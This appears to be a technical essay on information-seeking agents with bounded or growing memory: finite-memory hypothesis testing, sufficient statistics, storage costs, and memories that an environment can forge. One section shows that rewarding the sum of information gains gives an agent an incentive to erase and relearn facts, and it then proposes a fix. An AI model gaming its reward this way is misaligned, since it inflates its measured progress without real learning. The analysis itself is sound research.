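The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists what information an agent should seek and what it should retain as separate questions. An agent with a fixed memory has to answer them together. Suppose two cards lie face down, each equally likely to be red or black, and Θ is whether their colours match. The agent has a two-state memory and can look at one card per step. The colour of one card carries no information about Θ, so an agent that judged each update by the information about Θ it retained immediately afterwards would have no reason to store the colour. But an agent that stores it can look at the other card at the next step and replace the stored colour with the answer, which is 1 bit of information about Θ.

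A plan for T steps must therefore specify, for each step and each memory state, which action to take and which state to move to after each possible observation. If there are finitely many actions, observations and memory states, there are finitely many plans. Each has a definite value of R_T between 0 and log m. Maximising retained information at a stated time is therefore a well-posed goal, in the sense that at least one plan achieves the highest value.

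With two tosses of the coin and a two-state memory, there are 16 possible update rules at each step and so 256 possible plans. Remembering one toss and ignoring the other retains 0.28 bits. The best plans record whether heads has come up at all, or whether tails has, and either one retains 0.33 bits. A memory with three states could store the number of heads and retain all 0.48 bits.

Random choices cannot improve on the best of these plans. Suppose an agent uses random numbers W. An observer who learns both W and the final memory state has at least as much information about Θ as the memory state alone provides. The observer's information is an average over the values of W, and each value turns the agent's rule into one of the non-random plans, so one of those plans must do at least as well as the average. In their survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz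 (2023) reach the same conclusion for statistical decisions, provided that the rule may change from step to step.

The best plan guarantees that no other combination of actions and updates would, on average over the agent's prior, leave more information in that memory at time T. It doesn't guarantee any particular amount, and for a particular coin the memory may end in a misleading state. The goal gives the agent no reason to keep the information after T, or to prefer a bit about something important to a bit about something trivial.

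If Θ has only two possible values, retained information does limit how often the best guess from memory is wrong. The probability of error is at most half the remaining entropy in bits. An agent that starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and retains 0.9 bits of information about Θ has 0.1 bits of entropy left, so its best guess is wrong at most 5% of the time. The bound holds because the entropy curve for two outcomes lies on or above the straight lines joining its peak to its ends.

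### A hundred rewards for one toss

Adding up the information gain of each step gives a different goal. Suppose the agent tosses the coin of unknown bias, stores the result, erases it and tosses again. Its belief before every toss is the uniform prior, so each toss has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits. After 100 tosses the sum is about 28 bits, but the memory contains only the last toss, which gives 0.28 bits of information about the bias.

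Even an agent that forgot nothing would learn only 2.74 bits from 100 tosses. The additivity proof of Sun and colleagues doesn't apply to an agent that erases each result, because the proof requires each gain to start from the belief at which the previous one ended. Erasing the result returns the agent to its prior, so the next gain counts the same information again.

If the agent controls its own memory, rewarding the sum of its information gains gives it a reason to forget. A second toss is worth 0.20 bits to an agent that remembers the first and 0.28 bits to one that doesn't. The incentive is greater with the dial, because an agent that erases the number after every reading gains 3 bits each time instead of only once. This matters even if the agent doesn't set out to forget, because an agent whose memory is full has to overwrite something, and a reward for every gain favours overwriting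 whatever the agent would gain the most from learning again.

### Subtracting what the agent loses

Rewarding the net change in retained information at each step, R_t − R_(t−1), fixes the problem. The intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added, so the total is R_T − R_0, or R_T if the memory starts blank. The agent that keeps erasing its coin toss gains 0.28 bits for the first toss, loses 0.28 bits with each erasure and regains them with the next toss. After 100 tosses its total reward is 0.28 bits, which equals the information still in its memory.

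The net change has two parts:

R_t − R_(t−1) = I(Θ; O_t | M_(t−1)) − I(Θ; M_(t−1), O_t | M_t)

(O_t is the observation at step t, and the action is left out because the agent chooses it from M_(t−1).) The first term is the expected information gain, given what the agent still remembers. The other is the information that was in the old memory or the new observation but did not get into the new memory. For the second toss of the coin, with two memory states, the amounts in bits are:

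| Update after the second toss | Gained | Lost | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first result | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Replace it with the second | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Record whether either toss was heads | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) uses "forgetting" for ejecting useful information from memory and "implasticity" for failing to take in useful new information. The top row of the table shows only implasticity and the middle row only forgetting, and both lose the same amount of information.

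The agents in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) pursue reward, so they can forget anything that will not matter again. The paper therefore measures forgetting as the information about future observations that an update removes from the agent's state. An agent whose only goal is to learn a fixed Θ can't discard information on this basis, because evidence about Θ still counts at time T even if nothing like it is ever observed again.

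Rewarding net change corrects the total reward, but the agent still has to plan ahead. In the card example, the net change at the first step is zero whether or not the agent stores the colour. Gains and losses also cancel only if every step has equal weight, and a discount factor gives later steps less weight.

### Two other ways to value what is in memory

*Intrinsically motivated information foraging*, by Fasel, Wilt and colleagues (2010), rewards an agent at every step with the negative entropy of its beliefs about the state of the world. The agent receives more reward the more certain it is, so it would gain nothing by erasing and relearning a fact, because every step spent in ignorance lowers the total. Fasel and colleagues report that their agents found exploration policies that took account of the long-term effects of moving and sensing, and that these policies adapted to sensor noise,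 different amounts of prior information and limited memory. This is evidence that a learning agent can adjust to a small memory, but it does not guarantee how much the agent will know.

Their reward also differs from the information retained at a final time, because it favours learning early. Suppose the agent is in the hall with the coin and the door to the dial, with three actions left and enough memory for everything. If it tosses the coin, goes through the door and reads the dial, it ends with 3.28 bits. Its knowledge after each step is 0.28, 0.28 and 3.28 bits, which sum to 3.84. If it goes straight to the dial, reads it and stays there, it ends with only 3 bits, but the sum is 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, so an agent rewarded for what it knows at every step will skip the toss.

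Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, give a more general account that doesn't mention Θ. They describe memory as a list of numbers within fixed limits, and they value an observation by how much it changes the list. Their axioms require this value to vary continuously with the change in memory, to be lowest when every number changes by the same amount, and never to be negative. Another axiom requires that if the same observation keeps recurring, its value eventually falls below a threshold, which they call boredom.

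The account is meant to apply to any animal or machine whose memory a researcher can measure, even if the researcher doesn't know how it learns. Peterson and Verstynen deliberately ignore whether what is learned is true. They point out that people seek out fiction and false rumours, and they accept that learning a falsehood has positive value in their theory.

The value of a change is never negative, so forgetting does not reduce the total, just as returning to the start does not reduce the distance a traveller has walked. The boredom axiom excludes an agent that relearns the same toss forever, but it does so by assuming that repeated observations have a lasting effect. A memory that keeps overwriting the result violates the axiom, so the theory does not cover it.

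Peterson and Verstynen also prove that an agent can plan for this kind of value step by step, as it can for ordinary reward. Their proof assumes that the agent can perfectly remove the most recent observation from its memory, which is generally impossible with a small memory. For example, if a two-state memory records whether heads has ever come up, and the last toss was heads, the agent can't tell from its memory whether heads had also come up earlier, so it can't tell which state to restore.

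In simulations, an agent that switched between pure curiosity and pure reward-seeking, depending on which had just yielded more, collected at least as much reward as standard exploration methods. Most of these simulations measured curiosity by Bayesian information gain and gave the agent a separate memory slot for every action in every state, so they don't test an agent with too little memory.

### Telling two coins apart

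*Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) determines exactly how much a fixed memory can retain after unlimited experience under the best possible update rule, for the simplest case. In this case, an agent receives an endless series of independent observations from one of two known distributions and must decide which distribution they come from. It has m memory states and one update rule, which may use random numbers but may not change with time.

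The answer depends on how strong a single observation can be as evidence. Suppose that the coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. Heads is 3/2 times as likely from the first coin as from the second, and tails is 2/3 times as likely. The ratio of these two numbers is γ = 2.25. If both coins are equally likely at the start, the lowest possible long-run error probability is

P* = 1 / (γ^((m−1)/2) + 1)

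which for these coins is 1 / (1.5^(m−1) + 1). The table compares it with the error of a plain counter, which moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, stays put when it can go no further, and guesses according to which half of its range it is in.

| Memory states | Memory in bits | Error of a plain counter | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.308 | 0.229 |
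| 8 | 3 | 0.165 | 0.055 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

The formula comes from a limit on how differently the memory can behave with the two coins. For each state, let λ be the fraction of time the memory spends there with the 0.6 coin divided by the fraction it spends there with the 0.4 coin, and arrange the states in order of increasing λ. With either coin, the memory must in the long run cross any point in this order upwards as often as downwards. Swapping the coins multiplies the probability of any one move by between 2/3 and 3/2. So λ can rise by a factor of at most γ from one state to the next, and by at most γ^(m−1) across all m states.

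Let α and β be the error probabilities with the two coins. The limit on λ implies that αβ is at least (1 − α)(1 − β) / γ^(m−1). Setting α equal to β gives the formula.

Hellman and Cover approached the lowest possible error by changing how the counter behaves at its two end states. When the counter is in an end state and the next toss points toward the other end, it leaves only with a small probability δ. It therefore spends nearly all its time in the end states, where errors are rarest. With eight states and δ = 0.01, the long-run error is 5.8%, close to the limit of 5.5%.

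This rule is slow to correct a mistake, taking about 490 tosses on average to move the memory from the wrong end to the right one. An agent that could count heads without limit would need only about 60 tosses to reduce its error to 5.5%. Lowering δ further always brings the long-run error closer to the limit, but with δ = 0 the memory would never leave whichever end it reached first. So in general no rule is optimal for an endless series of tosses, although there is always a best plan for a fixed number of tosses.

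An eight-state memory can hold 3 bits, and unlimited tosses would settle the one bit of uncertainty about the coin. Yet the near-optimal counter retains only about 0.69 bits about the coin in the long run. No unchanging rule with eight states can retain more than 0.89 bits, because the best guess from its memory would then be wrong less than 5.5% of the time, which is below the minimum error rate for such rules. Errors persist because any sequence of tosses that could correct a wrong guess will also eventually come up when the guess is right, and can overturn it.

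A strong prior can make a small memory useless for guessing. If the prior probabilities of the coins are π₀ and π₁, the general formula is

P* = (2√(π₀π₁γ^(m−1)) − 1) / (γ^(m−1) − 1)

but it holds only if γ^(m−1) is at least as large as the prior odds. Suppose that one coin is nine times as likely as the other at the start. With two or three memory states, the agent can do no better than to name the likelier coin every time, and it is wrong 10% of the time. Four states bring the error down to 9.9%. A two-state memory can still retain a little information about the coin, but never enough to change the agent's mind.

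Randomness matters more here than for a plan that could change at every step. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proved that for any memory size there are problems on which every non-random, unchanging rule is almost as bad as guessing, while a random rule with just two states is almost always right. But for any one problem, the memory saved is limited. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) showed that a non-random rule can always do as well as a random one if it has enough extra bits, and that the number needed depends on the problem but not on the size of the memory.

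### Letting the agent choose which coin to toss

A pure learner also chooses its observations, which can make a small memory go further. In *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, Cover and Hellman (1970) gave an agent two coins of known bias without telling it which was which. Its goal was to toss the better coin as often as possible. If ℓ is the largest factor by which one toss can favour either possibility, and both are equally likely at the start, the highest achievable share of tosses with the better coin is

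ℓ^(m−1) / (ℓ^(m−1) + 1)

If the coins land heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, tails is twice as likely from the worse coin, so ℓ = 2. With eight memory states, the agent can come as close as it likes to tossing the worse coin once in every 129 tosses. If an agent with eight states instead has a single coin and must decide which of the two it is, γ is again 2.25, so the agent is wrong at least 5.5% of the time, or about once in 18.

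The agent with two coins does better because it can obtain strong evidence for either answer. Tails from either coin suggests that the other is better. With a single coin, tails is good evidence that the probability of heads is 0.8 rather than 0.9, but heads is only weak evidence for 0.9, because it is just 1.125 times as likely at 0.9 as at 0.8.

This agent's goal is to get heads rather than to learn about the coins. Cover and Hellman expected it to need some of its memory for testing the coins and some for using the result, but they found that it could use every state for testing. Once its memory was at one end, it could almost always toss the favoured coin.

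The formula also shows that telling similar coins apart takes a lot of memory. If the biases are 0.5 and 0.501, an agent with 500 memory states can toss the better coin only about 73% of the time, even with unlimited tosses.

### A clock is memory too

The limit on telling coins apart disappears if the update rule can change with time. Berg and colleagues describe a four-state rule, published by Thomas Cover in 1969, whose error probability falls to zero. One bit of memory holds the current guess, and the other records whether a run of identical results is still unbroken.

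The rule divides the tosses into blocks that alternately test for a run of heads and a run of tails. If every toss in a heads block is heads, the guess becomes "0.6". If every toss in a tails block is tails, it becomes "0.4". Otherwise the guess stays the same. The blocks slowly get longer. For these two coins, the i-th block of each kind could have about log₂ i tosses, so the thousandth would have about ten. The chance of getting ten heads in a row is 0.6% for the 0.6 coin and 0.01% for the 0.4 coin.

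With this choice, the probability that the 0.6 coin completes its i-th heads block falls roughly as i^(−0.74), and the sum of these probabilities over all blocks is infinite. The probability that it completes its i-th tails block falls roughly as i^(−1.32), and that sum is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the coin will complete infinitely many heads blocks but only finitely many tails blocks. After the last completed tails block, the guess becomes right and stays right. The same argument works for the 0.4 coin with heads and tails exchanged. Jack Koplowitz later reduced the number of states to three.

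The rule depends on which block the current toss is in, but its four states don't record this. Cover wrote that the toss number needs "external specification" if the memory is to count as truly finite. An agent that stored the number in its own memory would need 20 bits to count a million tosses, and more as the tosses continued. Berg and colleagues therefore restrict their survey to rules that don't change with time, so that any clock has to fit inside the memory.

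The four-state rule needs much more memory if its clock is counted. Over a million tosses, the clock takes 20 bits and the guess and run take two more, which makes about 4 million states. For the same coins, the lowest possible long-run error for an unchanging rule with only 32 states is less than one in 280,000.

A clock contains no information about Θ, since it shows the same time whichever coin the agent has. The rest of the memory can therefore still hold at most log m of information about Θ, but a clock can help the agent get closer to that limit. The same is true of plans for a stated final time T, which may have a different rule for every step. If the agent has to store the step number itself, a plan with m states needs up to m × T states.

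### Learning a quantity instead of a choice

If the coin can have any bias, no rule with bounded memory can converge on the exact value. Berg and colleagues cite a proof of this by Kontorovich and describe a simple rule that does about as well as possible. The memory has S states and holds a number from 0 to S − 1. After heads, the number rises by one with a probability equal to the current estimated share of tails. After tails, it falls by one with a probability equal to the estimated share of heads. This is like keeping a bag of S − 1 old results and replacing one at random with each new result.

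In the long run, the number is distributed exactly like the number of heads in S − 1 fresh tosses. An agent with a 101-state memory therefore never knows more about the bias than one that has seen 100 tosses, however long it runs. Its typical error for a fair coin is 0.05. Its memory has room for log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, but retains only 2.74 bits about the bias. Many reinforcement learning agents instead keep a buffer of their most recent experience, as does the simplified game-playing agent that Lu and colleagues describe. A buffer of the last 100 tosses takes 100 bits and retains the same 2.74 bits about the bias.

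Leighton and Rivest proved that no unchanging rule with S states can guarantee a mean squared error much smaller than 1/S for every possible bias. They conjectured that rules that don't use random numbers must do somewhat worse. Berg and colleagues disproved this by constructing such a rule whose error also shrinks in proportion to 1/S.

These memories don't fill up because each toss is weak evidence. When the unknown quantity is the average of a normal distribution with known spread, Hellman showed that a memory with m states can come as close as desired to the best accuracy that any list of m values allows. The agent picks m values across the range and moves to the next one up or down only when it sees an extremely large or small observation. Such observations are rare, but they are overwhelming evidence about which way to move. A single coin toss is never that strong, and the agent needs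 memory to notice a long run of heads or tails.

A memory can also be large enough to hold the answer but too small for the agent to find it in a reasonable time. Suppose Θ is a secret string of d bits, and each step gives the agent one clue, which consists of a random selection of positions and whether the number of ones in them is odd or even. An agent with enough memory to store the clues can solve for the string after about d of them. Ran Raz proved that an agent with less than d²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(d/25) clues. For a string of 1,000 bits, the agent therefore needs either at least 40,000 bits of memory or at least about a trillion clues.

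Raz's agent can't choose which positions each clue covers. If it could, it could ask about one position at a time and record the answers. It would then know the whole string after 1,000 steps, using 1,000 bits of memory for the string and another 10 to track which position comes next.

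## What does a memory that can grow guarantee, and at what cost?

An agent that keeps its whole history never has to overwrite one fact with another, so learning no longer conflicts with retaining. But the record grows with every step, and an agent with extensible memory, which can be enlarged as needed, has to get the extra storage from somewhere.

### What a complete record guarantees

If the memory at time T is the history itself, the retained information is I(Θ; h_T). Because gains add up in expectation, as Sun and colleagues proved, this equals the expected sum of the gains of the separate steps:

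R_T = I(Θ; h_T) = E[ḡ_1 + ḡ_2 + … + ḡ_T]

Here ḡ_t is the expected information gain of the action at step t, given everything that came before. For any finite T, an agent's best plans for learning as much as possible by time T are therefore the same as its best plans for knowing as much as possible at time T.

By the data-processing inequality, a smaller memory can't hold more information about Θ than the complete history it came from. It can't lead to better actions either, because an agent with the complete history can work out what the smaller memory would contain and act on that.

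The equality depends on the record being permanent. If the agent could delete entries, rewarding the sum of its gains would again give it an incentive to erase facts and relearn them, so the designer has to either make the record impossible to erase or reward retained information directly.

### Summaries that lose nothing

*The Bayesian Agent* (2012), a LessWrong post, calls keeping every observation "far from practical", partly because the number of possible memory states grows exponentially with time. According to the post, a shorter memory must preserve all the information about the world, and the agent must be able to update it using only its previous contents and the new observation.

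A summary that meets the first requirement is a sufficient statistic. S(h) is sufficient for Θ if p(θ | h) = p(θ | S(h)) for every history h, so once the agent knows the summary, the full history gives no further information about Θ. For the coin, the posterior after k heads in T tosses is proportional to θ^k × (1 − θ)^(T−k). It doesn't depend on the order of the tosses, so the numbers of heads and tails are sufficient. In the finite Markovian worlds of Sun and colleagues, the table of counts and the agent's current state are together sufficient.

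The second requirement means that the agent's summary must cover everything that affects how it will interpret later observations. In the earlier example with two face-down cards, the first colour reveals nothing about whether the two match, so a blank memory is still a sufficient statistic for Θ at that moment. But the agent needs that colour to learn anything from the second card. *The Bayesian Agent* recommends storing the posterior over the whole state of the world, which here includes the colours of both cards.

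Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, measure how much more memory an agent can need to keep a count current than to store it. The number of ones among the last 100 bits of a stream fits in 7 bits of memory. But to update that number, the agent must subtract each bit as it leaves the window, so it has to remember the bits that are about to leave. An exact running count takes all 100 bits, because any two different windows would eventually produce different counts even if the same bits followed both. Feng and Meng prove that allowing some error reduces the memory needed only gradually. For a stream in which each bit is a noisy copy of the one n places earlier, keeping the count over the last n bits to within a mean squared error of E² takes on the order of n/(1 + E²) + log n bits, provided that E² is well below the count's variance.

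This problem doesn't arise with the coin because no toss ever expires. At the other extreme, an agent's model class contains every computable environment. For any two different sequences of observations, some environment in the class produces one and not the other, so they lead to different posteriors. The posterior therefore identifies the entire history, and no smaller summary is sufficient.

### A hundred tosses

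Suppose the agent tosses the coin of unknown bias 100 times. Under the uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the count has an entropy of log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, and fits in 7 bits of storage. If the agent knew the bias, the count would still have an average entropy of 3.92 bits. The difference, 2.74 bits, is how much the agent expects to learn about the bias from 100 tosses.

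| Tosses | Storage for the full record | Storage for the count of heads | Information about the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 7 bits | 2.74 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 14 bits | 6.04 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 20 bits | 9.36 bits |

These figures assume that a clock outside the memory supplies the number of tosses. An agent that has to store the counts of both heads and tails for any number of tosses up to 100 needs 13 bits.

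Storage for the count grows as log T, while the agent's knowledge grows as half of log T. After T tosses, the typical error in the estimated bias is proportional to 1/√T, so the agent can distinguish only about √T biases, and log √T is half of log T. Sun and colleagues describe the total only as growing like log T. Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, gives the general rule that information about d well-behaved parameters grows as (d/2) log n plus a constant. His conditions exclude coins with a bias of exactly 0 or 1, but for 100 tosses his formula still gives 2.72 bits, close to the exact value.

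So each time the number of tosses doubles, the agent needs one more bit of storage and gains half a bit of knowledge. Other problems can require far more storage for each bit of knowledge. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) cites cases where the memory needed to hold everything relevant to the future is exponentially larger than the mutual information between past and future.

A memory also uses energy on irrelevant information. *Partially Observable Szilard Engines* (2021) studies idealised machines that turn information into work. According to the paper, running a memory takes at least kT of energy (Boltzmann's constant times temperature) for every nat it captures about the data, whether or not that information is useful. By that measure, a memory that keeps the count of heads needs at least 4.6 kT, although only 1.9 of the count's nats are about the bias. One that keeps the full record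 of the 100 tosses needs at least 51.9 kT, and the record reveals no more about the bias than the count does.

### When there are always more things to learn

Each toss of the same coin yields less information on average about its bias than the last. If the agent could toss a new coin every time, 100 tosses would yield 27.9 bits about 100 independent biases, and the agent would have to store all 100 results. Its knowledge and storage would both grow in proportion to time. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, find that the information a sequence's past carries about its future grows logarithmically with time if the model has a finite number of parameters. If the model has infinitely many, as when an agent learns an unknown smooth function, this information can grow as a power of time, which is faster than logarithmic growth but slower than proportional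 growth.

An agent in an unfamiliar building doesn't know how many rooms there are, so it can't set up its table of counts in advance. Mobin, Arnemann and Sommer (2014), in *Information-based learning by agents in unbounded state spaces*, solve this with the Chinese restaurant process, a rule for predicting results when new kinds can always appear. The name comes from the image of customers who tend to join crowded tables but sometimes start a new one. After t tries of an action in a given state, the predictions are:

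probability of known result i = n_i / (t + κ)

probability of a new result = κ / (t + κ)

Here n_i is the number of times result i has occurred, and κ sets how readily the agent expects a new result. Each state–action pair has its own process, and the table gains an entry whenever a new result appears.

The simpler version of the agent uses a fixed κ. The other version estimates κ after every observation by dividing the number of different results so far by approximately ln t + 0.577, where t is the number of observations. If 100 tries have produced five different results, κ is about 0.96 and the chance of a new result on the next try is about 1%. The estimate is rough when κ is far from 1. If all 100 results had been different, the most likely κ would be infinite, but the formula gives 19.

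The agent plans with predicted information gain, as Little and Sommer's earlier planner did. Each discovery adds a state to its model, so it has to compare models of different sizes. Mobin and colleagues add the missing results and states to the smaller model before comparing. If the smaller model lacks two possible results and reserves a probability of 0.1 for new ones, each missing result gets 0.05. If a state is missing altogether, each action in that state gets a uniform distribution over its possible results.

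They first tested the agents in Little and Sommer's maze of 36 rooms, averaging results over 200 runs of 3,000 steps each. The older planner, which was told the number of rooms and had a tuned prior, learned fastest. Both new agents still did far better than agents that acted at random, chose the least-tried action or sought out rarely visited states. The agent that estimated κ learned faster than the one with κ fixed at 0.25, the best value they had found.

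The second test was a chain of five states in which the agent could take small rewards anywhere or work its way to a large one at the far end. The agent explored for 120 steps and then used its model to collect reward for the other 880. It averaged 3,182 points, compared with 3,158 for the best of four published methods and 3,658 for an agent that had the best policy from the start. Its lead over the best of the four is within the margin of error, and Mobin and colleagues chose the 120 steps to suit this task. But unlike this agent, the competing methods were given the number of states.

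The last maze had no boundary and contained several states that were hard to leave. Over 6,000 steps, the agent that estimated κ covered a large area fairly evenly, while an agent that always chose the least-tried action stayed in a small region between two of these states. In a separate test, both explored for 750 steps, returned to the start and then collected reward for 250 steps, with more reward for states farther from the start. The agent that estimated κ earned 1,053 points and the other earned 812.

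These experiments don't guarantee how much of an endless world an agent will learn. They also don't account for the storage used, although Mobin and colleagues warn that planning takes more computation as the agent discovers more states. They add that their way of filling out the smaller model implicitly sets the value of a discovery relative to better knowledge of familiar places, and that a different balance might suit other environments.

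### When is another bit of storage worth buying?

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, note that in reinforcement learning the designer usually fixes memory capacity in advance. An agent could instead have an action that enlarges its memory. Let V(b) be the most information about Θ that the agent can retain at time T with b bits of storage. One more bit is then worth V(b + 1) − V(b).

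For the dial, a fourth bit of memory adds nothing, because three bits already hold the number. For two tosses of the coin, one bit of memory retains 0.33 bits of information and two bits retain 0.48, so the second bit adds 0.15.

Adding one bit of storage can also increase the agent's knowledge by more than one bit. Suppose the dial is in a safe, the agent sees the safe's three-digit binary code once, and it has one attempt at opening the safe. With two bits of storage, it can open the safe only half the time and can then keep at most 2 of the dial's 3 bits, so it retains at most 1 bit on average. With three, it always opens the safe, then overwrites the code with the dial's number and retains all 3 bits, which is at least 2 more than with two bits of storage.

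If each added bit of storage used resources that the agent values as much as 0.8 bits of knowledge, adding all three would be worthwhile, because the agent would gain 3 bits of knowledge for resources it values at 2.4. But the first bit alone would be worth at most 0.25, so an agent that judged each bit separately would never add any. This is the same mistake that keeps a greedy agent from going through the door to the dial.

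The price may also be time. Suppose that enlarging the memory from one bit to two takes a step in which the agent could have tossed the coin:

| Steps left | Retained with one bit of storage | Retained after buying a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 3 | 0.36 bits | 0.48 bits |

The agent should toss twice if it has two steps left, but if it has three, it should give up one toss for the extra storage. Storage is therefore most attractive to an agent with a long time left to use it.

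These comparisons require a price for storage in units the agent cares about. A pure learner's goal doesn't include its owner's money or electricity, so unless spending them reduces what it can learn, it will buy any bit of storage that lets it retain more about Θ. After two practice tosses, an agent that wants only to win the bet on the coin needs just one bit to record which side to call, while the pure learner still gains from a second bit.

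How much storage a pure learner can use depends on what it is learning. It needs only 3 bits for the dial, but to learn the exact bias of a coin it can use more for as long as it keeps tossing. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study a related goal for which extra capacity is always useful. Their agent seeks "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach has upper and lower bounds that depend on its capacity. Their goal concerns the agent's own changing behaviour instead of a fixed Θ, so their result doesn't show that every pure learner can always use more storage.

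A recurring penalty for memory has a different effect from a one-time penalty. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2024) models people who make the best possible decisions when they incur a penalty for remembering their own earlier thoughts. The bias in their beliefs never stops fluctuating, and their forecasts give too much weight to recent news.

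An agent can also use its surroundings as storage. Martin and colleagues call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier, as a folded page guarantees that the reader once saw it unfolded. They prove that an agent can drop at least one observation from a history containing an artifact without losing any information about the next observation. In their simulations, agents learned to find a goal on a grid of 169 locations. An agent that had 16 adjustable weights per action and could see the shortest path collected more reward than one that had 64 but no visible path. The agent still needs some internal memory, as a commenter on *how to disentangle the past and the future* points out, because it must hold what it has just read long enough to act on it.

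### When the environment can change the record

Notes left in the world can fade or be rewritten, and so can a computer's memory, because it is a physical object in the agent's environment. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) ask what an agent with unlimited computing power could still trust if the environment could alter its memory. In their model, the environment writes the entire memory after every step. It might only add the latest action and observation, but it could also erase any record or insert false ones.

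The guarantee of a complete record no longer applies, because its proof requires M_T to equal h_T. An agent may receive 2.74 bits about the coin and retain none, or hold a false record that makes it confident in the wrong bias.

The agent has one way to detect a forgery. If it always chooses the same action given the same memory, it can replay the record and check that it would have taken each recorded action. A record that fails this test is provably forged, but one that passes may still be false. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that lets the record grow by, for example, ten steps, deletes the last five, changes the latest remaining observation and repeats. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken. After 1,000 steps, the record has about 500 entries, about 100 of which contain false observations. By rewinding the agent, the environment can also gather more information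 about the agent's behavior than the agent can detect.

An agent with a trustworthy clock would notice steps missing from a forged history, so Orseau and Ring next consider forged histories of the right length. An environment can deceive some agents forever by switching between two such histories. This works on both prediction-seeking and reward-seeking agents, because in some environments both eventually behave in ways a program can predict, so the environment can forge actions they would have taken.

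The knowledge-seeking agent appears to be harder to fool. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can deceive it only finitely many times if the agent has a trusted clock. If the agent's actions were predictable, two environments could differ only in how they responded to an action the agent never took, and it would never learn which one it was in. That would contradict an earlier theorem that this agent eventually learns to tell environments apart.

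Orseau and Ring present this as an argument, not a proof. They concede that an environment might forge a consistent record by transforming the real one, without predicting the agent's actions from scratch. The earlier theorem also concerned agents with intact memories. Even if the argument is right, "finitely many" doesn't limit the damage, since one forgery could replace everything the agent knew, and detecting it wouldn't recover the lost record.

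Randomness can help when the environment keeps resetting the memory. In another of Orseau and Ring's examples, the environment gives the agent the same memory after each of its first two actions. After that, the environment gives a reward only if the agent's action differs from its second one, and otherwise restores the same memory. A deterministic agent repeats the same action forever and never gets the reward, while an agent that chooses between two actions at random is rewarded half the time. The earlier result that randomness can't improve on the best plan doesn't apply here, because an agent that can't tell which step it is on can't change its rule from step to step. Randomness also weakens the check for forgeries, because a random agent might have taken any of the recorded actions. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could verify its past.

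Orseau and Ring also try to design an agent that knows its memory may be false. It doesn't know how many steps have passed, so it must consider every environment that could have produced its present memory at any time, after any sequence of actions. It gives earlier times more weight so that the sum of the weights stays finite. Under this rule, a long record of random-looking actions is more likely to come from an environment that always displays that record than from one that faithfully copies the agent's actions. They suggest that there may be no perfect way to assign such probabilities.

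Their companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), goes further, first having the agent share its storage with the environment and then having the environment perform all of the agent's computation as well. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the most extreme version seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

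## Can the goal be defined when there is no last step?

Backward induction finds the best plan for an agent with a fixed lifetime. An agent whose memory can grow might run indefinitely, and defining its goal as the total expected gain over an unlimited lifetime fails because that total can be infinite. Sun and colleagues show this with the coin of unknown bias. The expected total over a lifetime T grows like half of log T, so it increases without limit as T does.

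Every policy that never stops tossing therefore has infinite value. An agent that tosses at every step stays about half a bit ahead of one that tosses at every second step, but both totals are infinite. Reading the dial adds 3 bits, but the total is infinite whether or not the agent ever reads it.

One could instead compare two policies at each finite time and prefer the one that stays ahead from some time on. This rule favours the agent that tosses more often, and also favours reading the dial. But the lead can switch between two policies forever, and sometimes every policy falls behind some other policy.

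### A limited amount to learn

The total stays finite if the prior has finite entropy. Lu and colleagues write the information in a history as the prior's entropy minus the entropy that remains, so an agent can never gain more than the prior's entropy. The dial can yield at most 3 bits. A coin whose bias is a whole number of percent, with all 101 values equally likely, can yield at most 6.66 bits. The uniform prior over all biases sets no such limit, because an exact bias has infinitely many digits. An infinite model class can still have finite entropy. For example, if the nth environment has probability 2⁻ⁿ, the entropy is 2 bits.

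Leike names discounting and a prior with finite entropy as two ways to make the value of an endless plan converge. He credits the finite-entropy result to Lattimore's *Theory of general reinforcement learning*.

The usual prior over all computable environments has infinite entropy. It gives environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. This prior is attractive because it gives every environment at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other computable prior gives it.

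That same property makes its entropy infinite. One computable prior gives the nth environment on a list, starting from n = 2, a probability proportional to 1/(n log² n). These probabilities have a finite sum, but each adds roughly log n times itself to the entropy, and those terms, proportional to 1/(n log n), have an infinite sum. Since −p log p rises with p when p is small, any prior that gives each of these environments at least a fixed fraction of that probability must also have infinite entropy.

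A steeper prior with weights 2^(−2K(ν)) has finite entropy, but it no longer guarantees every environment its fixed fraction. An environment whose shortest program has 100 bits gets a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the agent expects to gain very little information from checking whether its environment is that complex.

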